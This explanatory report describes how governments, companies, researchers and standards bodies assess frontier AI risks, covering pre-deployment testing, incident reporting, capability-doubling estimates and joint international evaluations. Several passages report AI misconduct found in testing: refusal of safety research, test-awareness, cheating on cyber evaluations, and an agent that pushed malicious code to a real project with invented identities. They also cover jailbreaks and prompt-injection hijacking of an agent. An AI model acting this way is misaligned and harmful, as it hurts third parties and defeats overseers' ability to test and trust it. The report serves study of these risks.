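# How researchers, governments, standards bodies and companies assess fast-moving AI risks together

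## Who holds which knowledge, and why speed matters

No single organisation knows enough to judge the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models have the models themselves and the records of how people use them. Governments have secret intelligence about hostile states and criminal groups, and they make the law. Researchers in universities and non-profits have developed many of the testing methods. Standards bodies know how to get competitors to agree on a text, and intergovernmental organisations can bring most of the world's states into the same discussion.

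Since 2023 these participants have set up ways to pool what they know. Government laboratories test some models before public release, and sometimes run tests together. Outside reviewers check companies' safety claims. Companies warn one another about new threats, and some laws require them to report accidents. Scientific panels summarise the evidence for governments, and committees write technical standards. The fastest of these arrangements can produce a judgement in days and the slowest takes years, which matters because the models change every few months.

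### What each participant knows and lacks

AI companies know the most. Industry produced 51 of the notable models of 2023 and academia 15, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a late-2024 article on the AI policy site of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. The share of people with new AI doctorates who stayed in academia fell from 42% in 2011 to less than 20% in 2022, when over 70% went to industry. A company can test a model months before outsiders hear of it, and it can retrain the model, delay it or cut off a customer. But it cannot inspect a competitor's model or read intelligence files, and outsiders have little reason to take its word about the safety of something it sells.

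In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much information stays inside a company. METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had obtained unusual access to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could "accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions took place, so readers know where the gaps are, but they still have to trust METR that the evidence supports its conclusions. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) called the redactions irresponsible, since OpenAI had already published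 detailed data on its internal use of AI and Google was starting to do the same.

Competition is one reason to withhold findings. Another is that some findings are information hazards, meaning true information that could enable harm if it spread. A reliable trick for getting past a model's refusals is an information hazard, and so perhaps is a test report that names the exact laboratory step where a model gave the most help to someone trying to make a poison. Other developers may urgently need this information because their models have the same flaw, but publishing it would also make it available to people who would use it to cause harm.

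Governments know things about attackers that companies mostly do not, such as which groups are looking for a biological weapon and what those groups have failed to work out. Someone who can read both this intelligence and a model's test results can ask whether the model's newest skill is the one a particular group was missing, which a company's own testers usually cannot do. Only governments can order disclosure, fine a company or ban a product. But they have lacked both staff who can test a frontier model and access to the model itself, which the company has to provide, either willingly or under a legal duty. Several countries have tried to solve these problems by setting up a national AI institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are the two mentioned most often.

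Researchers outside the companies bring methods and some independence. Their main method is the evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), developers now use the results to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold that calls for stronger safeguards, to find weaknesses that would allow misuse, and to look for undesirable tendencies such as bias. Evaluations are still unreliable. Scores come out too low if testers give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will, and small changes in the wording of a prompt can shift them.

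Researchers also depend on the companies they examine. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as firms that have given it access to models and let it use them for free. It also works with public bodies, including the UK institute and the European Commission's AI Office. These organizations adopt each other's methods. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR moved its tests in January 2026 from its own software to Inspect, an open-source testing tool that the UK institute built.

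Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) know how to get experts to agree on terms and methods. A formal standard is a document of requirements or methods that a recognised standards body has agreed by consensus, and much of the work is settling what words mean. For example, ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, defines "risk" as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good effects as well as bad ones. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm. Two firms could therefore both report a low risk and mean different things. Once a definition or method is in a standard, auditors can check against it and legislators can refer to it. But the committees have no models or usage data of their own, so they rely on the experts their members send, and consensus often takes years.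 Ziosi and colleagues point out that existing AI risk standards mostly address narrow systems, built for one job, because committees largely drafted them before frontier AI arrived.

The last group, intergovernmental organisations such as the United Nations and the OECD, can compare experience across countries and give a say to states that have no frontier AI company. The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Ziosi and colleagues caution that many such databases rely on voluntary reports, so they may over-represent incidents that caught the public's attention. Intergovernmental organisations can rarely compel a company to act, and they tend to start slowly. The OECD-hosted article gives the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the precedent. Scientists met in Villach, Austria, in 1980 and again in 1985, governments set up the panel in 1988, and its first report took another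 two years.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes between "sharing", "reporting" and "response", which people often treat as one activity when knowledge moves between these groups. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

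| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing, usually before harm | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Many-way | One-way, typically from company to authority | Depends on the context |
| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | The company's own teams and the affected parties |

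Suppose a company discovers that an odd phrasing makes its model write working attack code. Telling other developers that week, so they can check their own models, is information sharing. If a criminal has meanwhile used the phrasing to shut down a hospital's computers, and the law requires the company to notify an authority within a set number of days, that notice is incident reporting. Blocking the criminal's account, patching the model and helping the hospital recover are incident response.

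The Forum argues for keeping these apart mostly because of incentives. Sharing depends on trust, and companies will mention fewer flaws in a sharing channel if doing so triggers a legal duty to report them. A reporting deadline based on the assumption that the company already understands the cause will produce early and unreliable reports. A law that requires companies to send reports also doesn't ensure that the recipients can act on them.

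The Frontier Model Forum told a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that it takes no part in mandatory reporting, though it runs a channel for sharing information among its members. The Forum has an interest here, since its members are the firms that would have to report, and they gain from a narrow definition of "incident". Its point about trust still seems right. Near misses are a harder problem. The Forum would leave them mainly to voluntary channels, but a near miss shared only among companies never reaches a regulator, and regulators would often learn most from near misses.

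### How far capability moves before a judgement arrives

Officials and researchers sometimes ask for risk assessment in "real time". No arrangement is literally that fast, so it is more useful to treat real time as a matter of degree and to measure it. The lag of a mechanism is the time between a risk appearing and the mechanism delivering a usable judgement about it. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every D months. After t months it stands at 2^(t/D) times its starting value. If the mechanism has lag L, then by the time its judgement arrives the measure has grown by a factor of

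**2^(L/D)**

If a mechanism's lag equals the doubling time, the models it describes are always half as capable, on that measure, as current models. To keep growth during the lag below a factor of g, the lag has to stay under D × log₂(g), where D is the doubling time.

There is one widely used estimate of D. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time the task takes a human. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. A two-hour horizon means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's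 update of 20 November 2026, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

Some incident-reporting laws set a deadline of 15 days, or about half a month. With that lag, L/D is roughly 0.14 and the measure grows by a factor of about 1.1, so the judgement is slightly out of date when it arrives. A common allowance for writing an international standard is 36 months, which makes L/D 10, and the measure grows by a factor of about 1,000 (2^10 = 1,024).

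The second figure is an illustration and nobody should read it as a forecast. Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. A thousand times that is nearly fourteen years of full-time human work, far beyond anything METR can test; as recently as May its task set gave no reliable readings above 16 hours. The long-run result is also extremely sensitive to D, as METR's own successive estimates show:

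| Doubling time | Basis of the estimate | Growth in 15 days | Growth in 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | METR, models from 2019 to 2025 | 1.05 times | about 48 times |
| 131 days | METR, models since 2023, as of January 2026 | 1.08 times | about 330 times |
| 110 days (3.6 months) | Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 1.10 times | about 1,000 times |
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024, as of January 2026 | 1.12 times | about 5,100 times |

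The figures in the 15-day column barely differ, while those in the 36-month column range from 48 to 5,100, so the people who run a slow mechanism can't say how late it will be. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every variation. That is reassuring about the trend, but even a 10% error in a doubling time of 3.6 months would put the three-year figure anywhere from about 550 to 2,200.

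Two deeper doubts concern what the multiple means. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty climbs steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Naam questions whether METR's chart reflects real work. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from the chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in its own internal work and 41 times as long as those Google sees, and that the gap has been widening. This comparison converts scores on a broader capability index into METR's hours, which adds some uncertainty. But METR has itself found that AI agents do worse on messier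 tasks, and for everyday work inside companies D may well be longer than 3.6 months.

Task length does not measure risk. Ziosi and colleagues stress that capability evaluations show only what models can do. Risk also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards surround it and how bad the resulting harm would be. A model might double its horizon on software tasks without becoming any more useful to a poisoner. A small gain elsewhere could matter more than the whole thousandfold increase if it supplied the one missing step. The formula is useful for comparing mechanisms and for seeing roughly when a judgement has gone out of date.

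Measurement also takes time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, though the thousand or so test runs should need only about a day. The rest is spent setting up access, finding tools that suit the model, restarting failed runs, and having people check whether the model earned its score or cheated. At the November doubling time, time horizons grow by about 9% in two weeks, and deciding how to respond to the result takes further time.

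Expert judgement can go out of date nearly as fast. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, when the record was about five. By early March, Cotra considered the software forecasts much too conservative, because a new model had already reached an estimated 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026). November's figure of 27 hours was close to the original guess, but METR had changed the tasks in between, so the two numbers are not fully comparable.

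### From Bletchley to the national institutes

The first international summit on these risks took place at Bletchley Park in the UK on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which committed them to work towards a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI risks. That week the UK announced its AI Safety Institute, built from a government taskforce set up earlier that year. The United States announced its own institute at almost the same time and housed it in NIST. Japan and several other countries followed in 2024, and the institutes held their first joint meeting in San Francisco that November. Just before the meeting, the OECD-hosted article still described the international effort as a "patchwork" of institutions, reports and declarations whose mandates were partly unwritten.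 The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

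## Government testing of models before release

The British and American institutes, AISI and CAISI, both centre much of their work on pre-deployment testing, in which an outside party evaluates a model before its public release. AISI had begun testing by February 2024, three months after the UK announced its creation, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Pre-deployment testing brings officials closer to the model itself than any other way of pooling knowledge about AI risk. However, it depends on companies' goodwill, because neither institute can block a release or compel a company to hand over a model, and AISI quickly lost access in the autumn of 2026.

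### From the agreement to the published result

A test begins with an agreement, often a memorandum of understanding, which sets out how two parties will cooperate but normally creates no legal duty. AISI has one with Google DeepMind, and in May 2026 it announced a collaboration with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience to AI. CAISI's agreements cover testing before and after release, and joint research.

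The company then provides access. The version of the model that testers get matters a great deal, because the one customers use refuses many of the requests a tester needs to make. A refusal shows that the safeguards held that time, but not what the model could do for someone who got past them. Developers therefore often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. AISI can also switch off a company's classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests. To measure how hard the safeguards are to defeat, testers need every filter on. In February 2026 AISI published an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer a wide range of questions it should refuse. The method worked against the best-defended systems.

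The institutes test for risks that could cause severe harm and where governments have something to add. AISI's first published tests, in May 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemistry, biology, the ability to act autonomously, and safeguards. CAISI concentrates on national security. Its agreements allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other parts of government take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. In principle, this lets officials compare test results with secret intelligence about attackers.

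The time allowed for testing varies. A US executive order of June 2026 invites companies to give the government access up to 30 days before a wider release, and an earlier draft called for 90 days, according to Gizmodo. At METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by about 21% in 30 days and about 76% in 90. A longer review would be more thorough, but by its end the company would probably have a better model running internally.

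Testers also have to decide how much computing to use within that window, since too little lowers the scores. AISI found that raising the cap on an agent's computing even changed how fast frontier capabilities seemed to be advancing. Cheating, by contrast, inflates scores unless someone reads the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

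At the end, the testers give the company their findings, and the company decides how to respond. NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements". AISI also often publishes a summary. In spring 2026, for example, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks, and the second to complete one of AISI's multi-step simulated attacks.

In 2025, AISI tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage AI safety research. Anthropic supplied a pre-release snapshot of the model as part of a continuing collaboration, and AISI also tested two earlier models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. AI companies use their models to write code for safety research, and a model that secretly undermined this work could hide flaws in its successors. AISI placed the models in simulations of this work and observed their behavior. Such a test is harder to design than a capability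 test because testers need to learn what a model will do when it has the chance to misbehave, which they can't determine from its capabilities alone.

The testers confirmed no case of sabotage. They found that the Opus 4.5 snapshot and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety-related research, citing concerns about its direction, its scope, or their own involvement in training. Open refusal is far less dangerous than hidden sabotage, but it still hinders a company that wants its models to do this research. The snapshot was less likely than Sonnet 4.5 to remark, unprompted, that it seemed to be in a test. Both models could still distinguish tests from real use, so their good conduct may have depended partly on detecting a test. AISI published its account on 26 November 2025, two days after Anthropic released Opus 4.5.

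Security flaws are easier to fix than a tendency to refuse, which comes from training and cannot be patched quickly. In September 2025 OpenAI described how CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and operates software for its user. CAISI's engineers combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks an agent through the text it reads, which worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report. The product was already on the market by then, which is a reason to keep testing after release.

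### CAISI's agreements and its silence on American models

MeriTalk dates CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to August 2024, when the agency was still the US AI Safety Institute. Within months, it and its British counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published the results. The Trump administration kept the agreements but renegotiated them to match its own AI strategy. A spokesperson described them as "ongoing" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

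On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which makes the Grok models. In the same announcement NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on leading models that remained unreleased. Within weeks the Department of Commerce had removed without explanation the part of its website that described the new agreements, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

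In June, officials told CAISI to stop releasing its reports. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of them. The executive order of 2 June had just given part of the testing work to other agencies. According to a letter about the restriction from Senator Budd's office (2026), the order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to build "a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of advanced models. Those agencies also decide how capable a model must be before the process covers it. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order was assigning work CAISI already did to a new group.

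Five months later the Associated Press reported that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research" (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, ABC News, 2026). That is too broad, because CAISI seems to have stopped publishing only about American models. Since June, NIST has listed CAISI assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, and a joint assessment with AISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. It has also issued draft guidance. In an August letter to the Department of Commerce, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the latest assessments of Chinese models reportedly left out content manipulation, which implies that such assessments were still coming out. Little of the work on American models was public even before June. Most of the model assessments on NIST's list concern Chinese systems, and little has been published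 about the 40-odd evaluations.

CAISI has also lost people and standing. Its director Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days in April. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that politics or the industry will now influence the findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

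There is a reasonable case for classifying some results, since a precise account of how well a model breaks into computers would be dangerous to publish. But the government has been just as secretive about its procedures. It finalised its voluntary testing framework in August and had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Around the end of October, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to give a non-profit key documents about the framework, even though the government had reached an agreement with the group after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Knowing which agency tests a model, for how long, and what happens if it does badly would help other governments and researchers, and it is hard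 to see how it would help an attacker.

### The July 2026 test that reached real people

In July 2026, an AI agent that AISI was testing submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the evaluation. The agent then used invented identities to press for the code's approval, but a human reviewer refused it. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent tries to obtain a protected piece of data. It had left the agents' internet access on and switched off the companies' classifiers to see the most each model could do. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and AISI shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

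AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published a week later, counts the actions that went beyond the scope of the test:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in about a fifth of its runs, but that figure is not a reliable estimate of its general rate of misconduct. Most of these actions came from one long sequence by a single agent. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and working material that later agents found and used.

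AISI accepted part of the blame. Errors in some instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable by permitted means, though in some runs it overstepped even with correct instructions. AISI says it was too slow to revisit its decision to allow open internet access, which it had judged acceptable for earlier, weaker models. It also had no live monitoring of the runs. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access each time, is introducing live monitoring that can block actions, and is adding checks that each task has a legitimate solution. The episode is a small example of the lag problem inside a testing body, because the agents had become more capable while the safety assumptions behind the test had stayed the same.

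AISI and Anthropic then investigated the model's behaviour separately, and both published on 23 October. For *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic's staff worked from the original records, studying the main transcript closely and then the other eight in which Mythos 5 had overstepped. AISI's researchers rebuilt the situation as a simulation so that they could vary it and question the model about its actions. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other companies showed similar results.

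The second finding weakens the most reassuring explanation, that the model simply mistook reality for a game, because the attacks should then have largely disappeared when the model could recognise the harm. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems sensible, since otherwise a model could excuse almost anything it did in a test by writing that none of it was real.

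Both investigations found that newer Claude models behaved much better, but Anthropic and AISI differ over the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped. AISI cannot rule out that the newer models recognised the evaluation and were being careful. These explanations imply very different behaviour outside a test, and telling them apart would require a test that the models cannot recognise. Newer models do not always behave better. On 28 September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

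Anthropic had an interest in protecting its model and AISI in protecting its test design, so it helps that they investigated separately and published together. AISI also said it intended to work with METR on an independent review. The basic account came 7 days after discovery, and the two explanations came after 87 days. METR's measure grows by a factor of about 1.7 in 87 days, and by October companies and customers were already using newer models than the one under investigation.

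### The access dispute of autumn 2026

AISI began testing unreleased models on a voluntary basis in early 2024. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July 2026 the US administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Earlier that year, the administration had also stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, Bloomberg reported.

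In September Anthropic did not give AISI its new model, Mythos 5.1. The company had announced that the model was available only to some US organisations and that it was working with the government to expand access in the US and abroad. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the office of one of the officials who had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. A British official confirmed the report the next day. A senior administration official told Politico that the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before it shared the models with partners, and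 that it was entitled to review them first "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The security argument has some force, because a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws gives a head start to whoever uses it first, and a government would want to use that time to repair its own computers.

An order of review would be harmful mainly because time is short. Under the June framework, the US government gets a model at most 30 days before wider release. If it used the whole period, British testers who had to wait for the US review to finish could not test the model before release. AISI could still examine models already on general sale, but not Mythos 5.1, which no British organisation could obtain. The public would also have lost information, since CAISI had stopped speaking publicly about American models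 while AISI was still publishing results on them.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position and companies could again share models with AISI before release. The two newspaper reports appeared 17 days apart, but the restriction may have lasted longer, since nobody has published the date of either decision. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), interpreted the change as a sign of a softer stance on international safety work. It received no immediate comment from the president's representatives or either company. The administration's reasons are unclear, as is whether it would make the same request again.

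Two days later the UK and Canada renewed a partnership that dates from May 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three priorities: compatible security standards, more sharing of information, and closer technical work between the two countries' institutes. The two governments would share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They will only be "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The announcement does not mention the dispute with Washington, and the timing may be a coincidence. Sharing methods and staff can help the two institutes do better tests, but the agreement gives neither of them a right of access to models made by OpenAI or Anthropic.

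### Compulsory or voluntary access

The dispute strengthened the case for a legal right of access. Under a voluntary system, a company can withhold the model that most needs testing, and Anthropic did so for a while, though apparently at its government's request. Companies that submit their models accept delay and the risk of an embarrassing report, while competitors that don't submit theirs avoid both. Testers who need an invitation may also hesitate to publish unfavorable findings, although AISI's reports on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra suggest that it has not been especially timid. Transformer complains more broadly that the United States produces the best models but its system for vetting them has "little influence over real outcomes". A right of access would only partly address this, because a government can know what is wrong with a model and still have no power to delay it. The European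 Union has gone further than either country. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, though the power is aimed at models on the European market, not those still in development.

The main argument for voluntary access is that it makes tests more useful. Companies now give the institutes versions of their models with the safeguards removed, and fix some flaws within a day. A law can require a company to provide a model, but it would be hard to require engineers to be candid about its weak points, and a company that expected the results to be used against it might provide only the legal minimum. Voluntary agreements are also easier to change. NIST drafted CAISI's agreements to be flexible enough for rapid advances in AI. A statute would have to define which models it covers, and at current rates of progress that definition could be out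 of date before the first test. Compulsory access could also worsen security, because more people would have access to more models with their filters off, and the July incident showed that even a capable institute can lose control of such a model.

In September 2026 the obstacle was another government, though both sides tend to assume it is the company. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, which would give AISI firm control over testing of products meant for British customers. But it would have done little about Mythos 5.1, which was not on sale there, and it would have left Anthropic with a British legal duty that conflicted with an American request. AISI's access to the most advanced American models before release therefore depends at least as much on what the British and American governments can agree as on any power Parliament might give it. A compulsory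 power in the United States would bind the companies, but as long as CAISI publishes nothing about American models, the extra knowledge would stay inside the government.

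## Joint testing exercises by national institutes

Two competent laboratories can test the same model on the same questions and get different scores. A government that wants to rely on another country's results therefore needs to know how much the tester affects the score. Since late 2024, a group of national institutes has run joint exercises to find out.

Testers make many small choices before a model answers anything, such as how to word the prompt, which language to use, whether to include worked examples, what tools the model may use and how long it may run. They also choose how to score repeated attempts. Suppose a model solves a task in three of its ten attempts. A tester who averages the attempts reports 30%, one who checks whether the model ever succeeds reports a pass, and one who runs the task only once will probably report a failure. Testers often use another AI model, called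 a judge, to mark the answers, and it may mark more leniently than a person would.

### The pilot of November 2024

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, and their technical staff met every week to compare results. They used familiar public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Leading models had probably already come close to top marks on some of these, but the institutes were studying the testing process rather than the model.

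| Institute | School maths problems (GSM8K) | Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | Prompt used for reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (at first 89.9%) | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On the maths problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one. The teams shared their code and read the transcripts together. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's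 text, and to a limit on the length of its reasoning. Once they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Without the other teams' results for comparison, the Singapore team would have had little reason to doubt its first score.

The gap in reading comprehension scores came from a difference in prompts rather than a bug. The American team had spent extra time improving its prompt, which raised the model's score. Whether 73 or 83 is the right score depends on whether the tester wants to measure how the model performs with ordinary instructions or the best it can do.

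### The International Network and its change of name

The pilot was the first joint test by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States launched in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China signed the Bletchley Declaration but is not a member. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* pointed out China's absence before the launch.

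NIST's fact sheet on the launch of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) lists four areas of work: safety research, good practice in testing, common approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results, and inclusion and information sharing. In their *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), the network's members called for assessments that connect to real-world harms and that other testers can reproduce, but left each member free to assess risk in its own way.

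Within days, Hersey (2024) asked in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* whether political change in the two leading countries would hamper the work. The US stayed in the Network but is not listed as a participant in the next two exercises.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK took over as coordinator, while the US had been the first chair. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the Network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It also argues that people will adopt AI only if they trust it, and that good measurement helps build that trust.

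Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, treated the network's new name as part of a pattern. The British and American institutes had both removed "safety" from their names earlier that year. At the end of May 2026, NIST did the same with its AI Safety Consortium, whose expanded goals include innovation and adoption (The National, 2026).

One worry is that the institutes will keep measuring what models can do but lose interest in the harm they might cause, and there is some evidence for this. In 2024 the members wanted assessments tied to real harms, but by February 2026 they were unsure whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", an account of how what it measures could lead to harm. That month NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said that CAISI takes part to promote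 innovation, "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence. But measurement was always a large part of the work, and under its old name the Network began with school mathematics. It would matter more if the members stopped testing safeguards, fraud and hacking together. UK AISI's July update, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), describes guidance, essays and workshops but no new joint exercise.

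### Safeguards in ten languages

The exercise the Network presented in Paris in February 2025 tested whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Singapore institute tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Human reviewers then decided whether each reply was acceptable.

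On average, they accepted 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's, but the report does not specify which model received which score. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, and they were weakest against jailbreaks. Surprisingly, English did worse on privacy than several other languages.

The AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5% of replies in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Most often, the judge had accepted a reply that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. Translation also caused problems. The Canadian reviewers noticed that a prompt about copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer described an offence in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016.

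### Agents, fraud and hacking

The third and largest exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that plan, use software tools and carry out tasks on their own. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise in full.

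For the fraud and leakage strand, the Singapore team gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Hindi joined the list from the previous exercise, and Cantonese and Malay dropped out. Model A was large and closed, meaning that outsiders cannot download it, while Model B was smaller and open. Most tasks came from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones. All the tools were simulations, so a fraudulent transfer moved no money. The tasks covered three situations:

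| Situation | Example | The agent passes if it... |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful | Find a fake passport | refuses outright |
| The request is harmless, but something the agent reads contains a malicious instruction | A file tells the agent to send the user's money to a stranger | ignores or rejects the instruction without refusing the user's request |
| The request is harmless but vague, or carries a risk the user has missed | Post a list of tweets, one of which includes a password | finishes safely or asks for clarification |

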